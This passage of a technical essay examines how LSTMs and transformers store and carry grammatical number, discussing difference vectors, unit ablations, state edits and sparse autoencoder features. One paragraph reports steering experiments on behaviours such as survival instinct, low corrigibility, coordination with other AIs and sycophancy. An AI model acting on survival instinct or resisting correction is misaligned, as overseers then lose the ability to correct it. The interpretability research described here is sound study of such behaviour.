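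Those gains amount to 3 more correct sentences among the 41 originals and 18 more among the 369 nonsense variants, which is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. It is still evidence that the network uses the number it stores, because changing the state at the subject altered the choice of verb several words later while leaving most other predictions nearly the same. But all the steps went towards the correct number, and the experiment did not compare them with random steps of equal length. Pushing correctly handled sentences towards the wrong number would have been a more demanding test.

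### Two units that carry number over long distances

Lakretz and colleagues removed parts of the state instead of adjusting it. In the same kind of LSTM, they fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and tested agreement in simple sentences, with 600 examples per condition. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means removing the unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent.

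| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

Removing unit 988 lowers accuracy on singular subjects and removing unit 776 lowers it on plural ones, mainly when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. When the verb directly follows the subject, neither removal has much effect. On a large set of natural Wikipedia sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent.

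The gates of these units behave as they should if the units store number. At a singular subject, the forget gate of unit 988 clears the old content and the input gate lets in the new. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so later nouns do not overwrite the stored value. The output weights from both units have opposite signs for singular and plural verb forms, so the stored number directly affects the prediction when the output gate opens.

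A third unit, 1150, appears to control the timing. Its activity rises at the subject and stays high until that subject's verb, even when another verb comes in between, then drops abruptly. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. The weights of these connections are between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the mean of all the connections into the same gates. After the verb, the activity of unit 1150 turns negative, which has the opposite effect on the gates, so the number units can store the next subject's number.

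The rest of the network carries number too, but less reliably. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to read the subject's number from all the other units just after the subject, then applied it to later words. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is consistently wrong, its score stayed fairly high for a few words and fell to 0 around a second noun of the opposite number, because these units encode the number of the most recent noun. Ten of them have output weights like those of units 776 and 988. Removing those ten hurt the network's performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten did.

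Zero may not be a neutral value for a unit, and removing one unit at a time can miss information that several units share. The study's strength is that the removals, the gates and the output weights all support the same mechanism. The main findings also held in LSTMs trained from other starting points and with other settings.

### What this mechanism does to a difference vector

If the Leuven network worked in a similar way, a singular-minus-plural vector computed from its states would be concentrated in a few components. Suppose the unit for singular subjects holds −1 after a singular and 0 after a plural, and the unit for plural subjects holds 0 and −1. In these two components, the difference vector is (−1, 1), which lies at 45 degrees to each unit's axis. The vector would describe the pair correctly, but it would not show that the two units are separate and that the network can lose either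 one without losing the other.

Short-range units can change the difference vector even while long-range units still store the subject's number. Suppose that singular and plural subjects initially differ by 1 in each of two long-range and ten short-range units. After another noun, the short-range units encode that noun, so sentences that differ only in their subject now differ only in the two long-range units. The cosine similarity between the earlier and later difference vectors is √(2/12), or 0.41. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred this kind of change from their probes.

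It also explains how a readout can be consistently wrong. Suppose each of the 12 units is 0.5 above its midpoint for one grammatical number and 0.5 below it for the other. Just after the subject, the dot product with the unscaled difference vector is 12 × 0.5 = 6. After a noun of the opposite number, ten units switch and the dot product becomes 2 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −4. This indicates the wrong number, although the two units that matter for the verb still hold the right one. A difference vector for long-distance storage should therefore be computed from states that follow an intervening noun, with that noun's number balanced across both classes.

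The release of number after the verb affects the Leuven curves more directly. A network could keep a subject's number perfectly until the verb and then drop it. If the verb arrives within one word of the subject in half of all sentences, within two words in three-quarters and within three in seven-eighths, the average influence of number across the corpus falls to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A network that loses half of its remaining information about number at every word, whatever the sentence, would produce the same curve. The gradual decline that Verwimp and colleagues found is therefore compatible with both precise, grammar-driven storage and plain fading.

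### Adding the difference vector to the state

A difference vector d can itself serve as an edit. After the network reads a singular subject, one can add plural minus singular to the state:

s′ = s + αd

With α = 1, the edit is as large as the average difference between the classes. If the network uses this direction, the edit should make plural verbs more probable at the verb's position and change little else. This tests whether the direction is enough to change the verb. To test whether the network needs the direction, one can remove the component along d by setting the state's position along it to the midpoint of the two classes.

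In an LSTM, the edit should cover both the cell state and the hidden state in every layer. Changing only the hidden state after the subject would affect the next prediction and the gates at the next step, but leave the old number in the cell state. An edit just before the verb tests only whether the network uses the number. An edit just after the subject also tests whether the network stores it, because the change has to persist through all the later forget gates.

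In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried this kind of steering in modern recurrent models, Mamba (2.8 billion parameters) and RWKV-v5 (7 billion). Like Braun and colleagues, they computed each steering vector from questions with two answers, one that showed a certain behaviour and one that did not. The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or changes), hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

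Adding the vectors to Mamba's residual stream, with multipliers between −3 and 3, changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15. This largest change was for survival instinct. In a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed. These figures come from the best layer for each multiplier, so they are upper estimates of the effect of using one fixed layer.

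Paulo and colleagues also computed mean differences between recurrent states and added these to the state, which worked in both models. Making this edit together with the residual-stream edit generally had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two. They suggest this is because editing the residual stream already changes the state.

Their informal examples of free text are more relevant to grammatical number than their multiple-choice scores. They computed a state difference from a single pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to RWKV's state once, just before the model began a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. Edits to a transformer's residual stream usually have to be repeated at every new token, but RWKV's recurrent state carried this edit forward without repetition. It would have to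 carry an edit to grammatical number from the subject to the verb in the same way.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations in Mamba and similar models by 5 or 2. In the smallest Mamba, they selected 668 of the 768 candidates in one layer. Performance improved by an average of 8.27 per cent over seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual tasks. Multiplying an activation strengthens whatever it already encodes, so this edit could make a singular state more strongly singular, but it is not designed to make the state plural. Wang and Reid edited Mamba's recurrent state to replace one concept with another, but did not test grammatical number.

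No published experiment appears to change grammatical number in a recurrent language model by adding or removing a mean difference. The repairs by Giulianelli and colleagues come closest, but they used a probe's gradient instead. Running the experiment on an LSTM of the size used in Leuven would take little compute. It would need sentences whose subject and verb are a few words apart, random vectors of the same length as a control, and a comparison with nouns in object position, where the same edit should not affect the next verb.

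### Mean differences and learned directions in transformers

There is direct evidence that transformers use the subject's number, stored along a single direction, when choosing the verb form. According to *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, writes the subject's number along one direction. A later neuron has a positive activation for plural subjects and a negative one for singular subjects, and it raises the scores of the matching verb forms.

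Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared several ways of finding such a direction. They used the Pythia family of transformers and pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The guard behind the managers" and "The guards behind the managers". For a direction a of length 1, they took the model's internal vector b from one sentence and replaced its component along a with that of the vector s from the other:

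b′ = b + ((s − b) · a) a

They then measured how far the log odds moved from the original verb form towards the other one. For each layer, they took the result at the position in the sentence where the edit worked best, then averaged these results over layers. They derived each direction from 400 training examples and evaluated it on 100 others.

The mean difference and the probe use only the internal vectors and their labels. A third method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction so that the edit changes the output as much as possible. The table gives the results for number agreement in the model with 410 million parameters, along with the effect of replacing the whole vector. The probe column shows the better of two probes.

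| Between subject and verb | Mean difference | Probe | Learned direction | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *behind the managers* | 4.55 | 4.96 | 5.63 | 5.09 |
| *that hated the manager* | 3.72 | 4.32 | 4.97 | 4.42 |
| *that the customers hated* | 4.52 | 5.46 | 5.61 | 5.01 |

A value of 4.55 means that the edit multiplies the odds by about 95. Random directions gave values of no more than 0.04. The mean difference alone produces 84 to 90 per cent of the change in log odds produced by replacing the entire vector, so most of what the model uses for agreement at these points lies along this difference.

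The learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector, which is a reason for caution. The replacement vector comes from a real sentence with the other number, so an edit with a larger effect does something that changing the subject does not. Arora and colleagues also found that distributed alignment search produces an effect even in an untrained model. A direction trained on the output can therefore affect the verb through routes that the model does not normally use for number.

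To correct for this, they adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. They replaced the two verb forms with the arbitrary words *dog* and *give*, measured how well each method could switch between them, and subtracted the result. The mean difference then scored higher than the learned direction in all three constructions, for example 5.95 versus 4.46 with *behind the managers*.

That comparison is too favorable to the mean difference. Its corrected score is higher than its original one, which implies that the edit moved *dog* and *give* in the wrong direction and that subtracting this negative effect raised the score. This is probably because *give* is a verb form that goes with plural subjects, so it is not an arbitrary word in this position. Without the increase, the scores would be about 4.55 for the mean difference and 4.46 for the learned direction. The other two constructions give similar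 results, so the two methods score about the same once the learned direction's score excludes the credit for fitting arbitrary labels.

The advantage of learned directions varies with the model and the task. For *behind the managers*, the mean difference had 58 to 82 per cent of the effect of the learned direction in the five models from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The gap was much wider in the largest of these models when averaged over all 29 tasks in the benchmark, many of which do not involve agreement. The average effect there was 3.22 for the mean difference and 10.24 for the learned direction.

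Even for a single property, the effect of an edit can depend on what the property is used for. In "The farmer behind the actors embarrassed himself", the subject's number determines the choice between *himself* and *themselves*. For this choice, the mean difference scored 1.92, compared with 3.90 for the learned direction and 4.00 for the whole vector. A successful edit therefore supports a claim about only the use tested, such as verb agreement, and other uses of number need their own tests.

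The direction found by linear discriminant analysis, which is a filter rather than a pattern, worked poorly as an edit, scoring between 1.15 and 2.22 in the three agreement constructions. This fits the argument by Haufe and colleagues that the weights that best extract a signal are a poor guide to where the signal is.

The probes slightly outperformed the mean difference, which seems to contradict this. But Arora and colleagues trained them with a strong penalty on large weights, after finding that probes without a penalty made worse edits. The weight vector of a logistic regression points along the mean difference when the classes are of equal size and the penalty is very strong, so their probes fall between a pure filter and a pure pattern.

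These results come from pairs of sentences that differed only in number, so the class means did not differ in frequency, meaning or the proportion of names. A difference vector from all the tagged nouns in a corpus, like the one from Leuven, does not control for these differences and might make a less precise edit.

### Edits taken from the output weights

Another way to change the verb is to start from the verb forms themselves. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, edited the final layer of two transformers along the gradient of the difference between two scores, such as those of *are* and *is*. In the final layer, that gradient is simply

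w_are − w_is

where each w is the output vector of a word. With several verb forms on each side, such as *are* and *were* against *is* and *was*, the gradient points along the difference between the two groups' mean output vectors. The edit therefore also uses a difference vector, one that describes the output table instead of the embeddings or the states.

An edit along this direction must raise the odds of *are* in any model, even one that does not represent number, because the scores depend linearly on the final vector. A change of verb therefore would not show whether the network uses the number it stores. Khorasani and colleagues instead measured how the edit affected two probes, one for the subject's number and one for the number of another nearby noun. Completeness measures how fully the subject probe switches to the new number, and selectivity measures how little the other probe changes.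 Both scores range from 0 to 1.

On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the output-based edit had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81 in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. AlterRep, which pushes the vector across the boundary of a trained linear classifier, scored 0.95 and 0.65. In Pythia with 70 million parameters, the output-based edit scored 0.93 and 0.85, and AlterRep scored 1.00 and 0.32. Moving the vector towards another verb form therefore changes the subject number that the probe detects. Verb form and subject number may be nearly the same thing by the final layer, where the network only has to choose the word. The study did not include the mean difference in its main comparisons, so it does not show whether that vector or the output-based one makes the cleaner edit.

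An LSTM's prediction is also linear in its last hidden state, so one could compute the dot product of the singular-minus-plural hidden-state vector at each delay with the mean output vector of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", a network that stores number until it is needed should give a small value at *near* and a large one at *cars*, just before the verb.

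## Whether singular and plural are two ends of one direction

Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues explain that linguists have treated grammatical number both as a feature with two opposing values and as a feature of plurality that pluralisation adds to a singular word. These descriptions give two hypotheses about a network. The binary hypothesis is that singular and plural nouns carry opposite marks, and the privative hypothesis is that only plural nouns carry a mark. A difference vector runs from one class mean to the other, which makes singular and plural look like opposites, as in the binary hypothesis.

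Word forms across languages tend to follow the privative pattern. The linguist Joseph Greenberg observed in 1963 that some languages never give the singular an ending, while no language leaves all its plurals unmarked. Some words are exceptions, such as Welsh *plentyn* (child), which adds an ending to *plant* (children). However, an LSTM that reads whole words has no access to the ending of *cats*, so any privative code in its vectors has to come from how people use the words.

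### Two codes with the same difference vector

Let n be everything in a noun's embedding apart from number, and let v be the step from singular to plural.

| Code | Singular | Plural | Plural minus singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | n − ½v | n + ½v | v |
| Privative | n | n + v | v |

The difference vector is v in both cases, so its cosine similarity with any other direction and its relative memory are also the same. Centring does not help distinguish the two codes, because subtracting the midpoint of the two means leaves those means at −½v and +½v under either code.

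A reference point without number would distinguish the two hypotheses. The class means, measured from that point, would be opposite vectors under a binary code, while the singular mean would be zero under a privative code. Such a point is hard to find among English words. Adverbs have no number, but they also differ from nouns in other ways. For example, if singular and plural nouns are at −1 and 1 on a number axis, and all nouns are 3 away from the adverbs on another axis, then the noun classes are at (−1, 3) and (1, 3) relative to the adverbs. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, even though their number components are exact opposites. The noun *sheep* has one form for both numbers, but its embedding mixes the two uses and would probably fall between the classes under either code.

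The alternative is to measure what each class contributes to a prediction. Suppose the log odds of a plural verb against a singular one equal the noun's contribution plus a constant.

| | Binary | Binary, singular more common | Privative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a singular noun | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Contribution of a plural noun | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Constant | 0 | −1.27 | −2 |
| Total with a singular noun | −2 | −3.27 | −2 |
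| Total with a plural noun | 2 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Total without the noun | 0 | −1.27 | −2 |

Replacing a singular noun with a plural one raises the log odds by 4 in every column, but the columns differ in the log odds without the noun. A privative code requires both a preference for singular verbs without the noun and no contribution from a singular noun. The preference alone is not enough, because the middle column has it too. Its constant, ln(22/78), only reflects that about 78 per cent of nouns are singular.

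The two codes lead to different errors as the network's memory of the noun fades. Suppose the noun's contribution halves with each word. Under the binary code in the first column, the totals shrink from ±2 to ±1 and then ±0.5, so the network still favours the right verb form for both numbers. Under the privative code, the total for a plural noun falls from 2 to 0 and then to −1, while the total for a singular noun stays at −2. After two words, the network gets every plural wrong and every singular right. The difference between the classes is 4, then 2, then 1 under both codes, so a measure based on the difference vector would show the same fading.

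### Splitting an LSTM's prediction into contributions

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) measured such contributions in the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. They extended contextual decomposition (Murdoch and colleagues, 2018), which splits each cell state and hidden state into a part that comes from chosen words and a part that comes from everything else. The score of each possible next word depends linearly on the hidden state, so it splits in the same way.

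Because tanh and σ do not split into sums, the method adds the inputs of each function in every possible order and averages the change that each input makes. This average is called the Shapley value. For example, suppose the function is tanh(3), which is 0.995, and the words supply 2 of the 3 while a constant supplies 1. The words add tanh(2), or 0.964, if they come first, and 0.995 − tanh(1), or 0.233, if they come second. Their average contribution is 0.60, and the constant's is 0.40.

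Each gate then has three parts, which come from the chosen words, the other words and the network's constants (the vectors b in the LSTM equations). Multiplying these by the parts of the old cell state and the new candidate content gives 15 terms per step. Jumelet and colleagues chose to attribute content from the subject to the subject even when a later word set the gate that let it through, because the subject determines the form of the verb, while the words in between determine when the network needs it.

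They then predicted the verb from selected contributions alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Subject only" includes the subject's interactions with the constants, and the last column excludes them.

| Sentence | Whole network | Subject only | Constants only | Subject without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| the boys greet | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
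| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

With the constants alone, the network nearly always chooses a singular verb when another noun comes between subject and verb, whether the subject is singular or plural. A plural subject alone is enough to produce a plural verb. In three of the four singular conditions that Jumelet and colleagues tested, a singular subject alone produces a singular verb less reliably than the whole sentence does, so some of the network's preference for the singular must come from elsewhere. They concluded that singular is the default and that a plural verb needs explicit evidence. A second, independently trained language model gave similar results.

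The last column complicates a purely privative reading, because singular subjects still lead to singular verbs more often than not without the constants. These scores also include a separate set of constants in the output layer, which favour plural verbs. Leaving those out as well raises the three singular figures in that column to between 83.5 and 88.7 per cent. By this calculation, singular nouns carry evidence for a singular verb.

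However, the result depends on how the method divides credit. In an earlier version, Jumelet and colleagues always added the constants first, which gives them 0.76 of the 0.995 in the example above and leaves the words with 0.23. The same three figures were then between 7.7 and 14.8 per cent. A singular noun that contributed almost nothing could produce this result, because the output constants would tip the choice towards the plural. Jumelet and colleagues prefer to average over all orders, since this treats every input alike. But the constants are always present, so adding them first is a reasonable way to measure what a noun adds to the default. Both versions support a singular default, but they differ on whether singular nouns have a mark of their own.

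The singular default does not follow the frequency of the verb forms, since plural forms occurred more than five times as often as singular ones in the training text. However, English plural verbs look the same as infinitives, so this count is probably weak evidence of which form is more common after a subject. Models can also prefer plural verb forms early in training. *Language acquisition* (2023) reports that language models' accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply at first and then dropped, while accuracy on singular verbs dropped and then rose. On constructions the models learned later, the bias towards plural verbs lasted throughout training, so a singular default is not universal.

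### A default for *he* and *she*

Jumelet and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for gender. They gave the LSTM unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as "The father likes the woman, because", and compared the probabilities of *he* and *she* as the next word. One set used nouns with a clear gender, and another used jobs stereotypically associated with men or women. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which *he* was more probable.

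| Subject and object | Clear gender | Stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 84.6 |

The constants alone favoured *he* in every sentence. Nouns such as *bride* overrode this default, but jobs such as *nurse* usually did not.

Here the default matches the more frequent word, since *he* occurred nearly four times as often as *she* in the training text. The output constants alone multiply the odds of *he* by about 5.3. They could simply be adjusting for frequency, like the constant in the middle column of the earlier example, and male and female nouns could still have opposite marks. Jumelet and colleagues did not report the nouns' contribution without the constants for this task, so the results cannot rule that out.

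### Editing number in three transformers

Editing singular and plural nouns separately is a more direct test. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) did this in the transformers Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a much longer learned list. A feature's strength is normally zero or positive, so a binary property should need one feature for each value.

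They searched for features that differed between paired sentences in which only the number of the subject changed, such as from *man* to *men*. They then set a feature at the noun to its strength in the other sentence and measured how far the model's preference moved for 367 pairs of verb forms. A score of 1 means the preference moved all the way to its value in the other sentence.

The table gives the scores for the main number feature in each model's embeddings. The first score in each cell is for making a plural noun singular, and the second is for the reverse.

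| The model has to choose a verb for | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| *man* in "The man in the park" | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| *man* in "The man that the dog sees" | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| *dog* in "The man that the dog" | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

All of these features are strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. The search of the three models' embeddings found only one feature with the opposite pattern. It was in Llama and mattered for only one type of sentence. In Pythia, features for singular nouns also appeared in a set of longer sentences. Removing plural features generally turned verbs singular, while removing features for singular nouns and verbs had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that the models mainly use a privative code.

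The larger scores for removal do not by themselves support this. If verb choice depended linearly on number, adding v would have as large an effect as removing it, under either code. In Llama, adding the main plural feature had a larger effect than removing it. Pythia may need several plural features together to treat a noun as plural, which could explain its asymmetry. For "The man that the dog sees", the scores from removing each of eight features separately add up to 3.6, while those from adding each separately add up to only 0.79.

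The near absence of singular features is better evidence, but it could be a result of the autoencoder having to represent each vector with few features. The autoencoder can rewrite the binary pair n − ½v and n + ½v as n′ and n′ + v, where n′ = n − ½v. It then needs a number feature only for the plural, which is the rarer class, so a binary code in the embeddings could also yield mostly plural features.

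Near the verb, the most important effect of a plural noun in Pythia, in every type of sentence, was to suppress a feature that otherwise selects singular verbs. This fits a singular default, although Solinsky and Pakhomov did not find out what activates the feature. Pythia also has features that promote plural verbs. In its middle layers, one feature for singular subjects and another for plural subjects have opposing effects on whether the model chooses a plural verb. A model can thus mark mainly the plural on nouns but both singular and plural further on.

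One plural feature is strongest on words for people and organisations, such as *women* and *companies*, another on words for objects, such as *lamps* and *buckets*, and a third on words from art and religion. This agrees with Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues, who found that the step from singular to plural varies with the kind of noun. Gemma and Llama each had a single dominant number feature, so larger models may represent plurality more uniformly.

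An LSTM has no attention heads, so the findings about how these transformers carry number from noun to verb do not apply to it. The results for the embeddings are more relevant, because both kinds of network look up a learned vector for each word or word piece and learn by predicting what comes next. Another lesson that applies to the Leuven method is that a search based on derivatives can miss features that work. When Solinsky and Pakhomov searched this way in one type of sentence, the top 60 candidates included only one of three plural features that worked when changed by a realistic amount.

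### LSTMs with marks for both values

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* identified separate singular and plural units in the same English network that Jumelet and colleagues studied. The separate singular unit suggests that the network does not represent singular only as the absence of plural. The two units also inhibit each other, which helps give the output layer a clear signal for one number or the other.

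A network can have a singular unit and still treat the singular as its default. In "the boy near the cars greets", the noun *cars* activates other units that favour a plural verb. A constant preference for the singular may be too weak to outweigh them, so the network benefits from also storing positive evidence that the subject was singular.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same mechanism in 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting points. Italian is a cleaner test because its plural verbs have different forms from its infinitives. The researchers zeroed the units that mattered most for agreement, one after another. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two units and eventually to about 10 per cent, so the networks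 chose the singular verb most of the time.

The singular noun next to the verb could explain part of this fall, since the remaining units tend to follow the number of the most recent noun. But in all 20 networks, before and after the removals, accuracy was higher for singular subjects followed by a plural noun than for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Lakretz and colleagues therefore concluded that every network had a default bias towards the singular.

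In 19 of the networks, the most important unit held the subject's number until the verb. In seven of these, a single unit stored singular and plural with opposite signs. In the network examined most closely, this unit was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Zero is a natural reference point because a unit whose output is zero adds nothing to any word's score. These seven networks had a binary code in their main number unit but still defaulted to singular in their predictions, so we cannot infer from the default alone which code a network uses to store number.

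Gender gave a different result. Removing three units brought the Italian networks close to chance at choosing an adjective's gender, with average accuracies of 56 and 52 per cent in the two difficult conditions. Accuracy did not fall below chance for either gender, so there was no clear default. The masculine default that Jumelet and colleagues found for English pronouns may therefore be specific to that language or task.

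### Common and proper nouns

The common-proper difference vector leaves the same question open. A network might mark proper nouns and treat common nouns as the default, do the reverse, or mark each class separately. Verwimp and colleagues found that the state keeps this distinction longer than number, which could mean that it stores a mark for proper nouns and nothing comparable for common nouns.

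Testing how a model encodes the difference between common and proper nouns requires a prediction that depends on that difference, such as whether another name comes next, as in *John Smith*. Verb agreement is unsuitable because it does not depend on whether a noun is common or proper. One could remove each noun's contribution in turn and measure the probability of a following name. If removing a common noun's contribution hardly changed that probability, but removing a proper noun's lowered it sharply, that would favour a code in which only proper nouns are marked.

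### Properties with three values

Adjectives have a base form, a comparative and a superlative, such as *old*, *older* and *oldest*. One difference vector describes only one contrast between them. Two vectors are enough to describe all three, because the third follows by addition:

(*older* − *old*) + (*oldest* − *older*) = *oldest* − *old*

Here "singular" and "plural" each stand for the mean of their class. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the idea of a concept as a direction to features with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. They represent such a feature by a vector with a definite length instead of a direction between two opposites. For a property with k values, they proved that, under certain conditions, the vectors for those values form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions, which is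 a line segment for two values, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

When a property has three values, the angles between its difference vectors can give information that a single difference vector cannot. The table gives the cosine similarity between comparative minus base and superlative minus base for three possible codes.

| Code | Base | Comparative | Superlative | Cosine similarity |
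|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Base unmarked, separate marks for the others | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| A separate mark for each form | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

The cosine alone is not enough to identify the code. Adding the same vector to all three class means leaves it unchanged, and marks with other lengths or angles would give other values. If the three classes are random groups of words of equal size, the two difference vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, because both subtract the same noisy mean. If the base class has ten times as many words as each of the others, its mean is less noisy and the cosine is about 0.09. Any observed cosine therefore needs to be compared with the value for random classes of the same sizes.

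Any three points that do not lie on one line form a triangle, so a triangle is not evidence of a special code either. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a related objection to Park and colleagues, that the same shapes appear almost everywhere, including where they should not.

Verwimp and colleagues measured the comparative and the superlative separately against the base form and found similarly low relative memory for both. These two scores do not determine how well the state distinguishes *older* from *oldest*. If changing the base form to the comparative moved the state by the same vector as changing it to the superlative, the state would show only that the adjective was not in its base form. If the two changes moved the state in opposite directions, it would separate comparatives from superlatives better than it separated either from the base form. Measuring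 the third difference vector, superlative minus comparative, would distinguish these cases.
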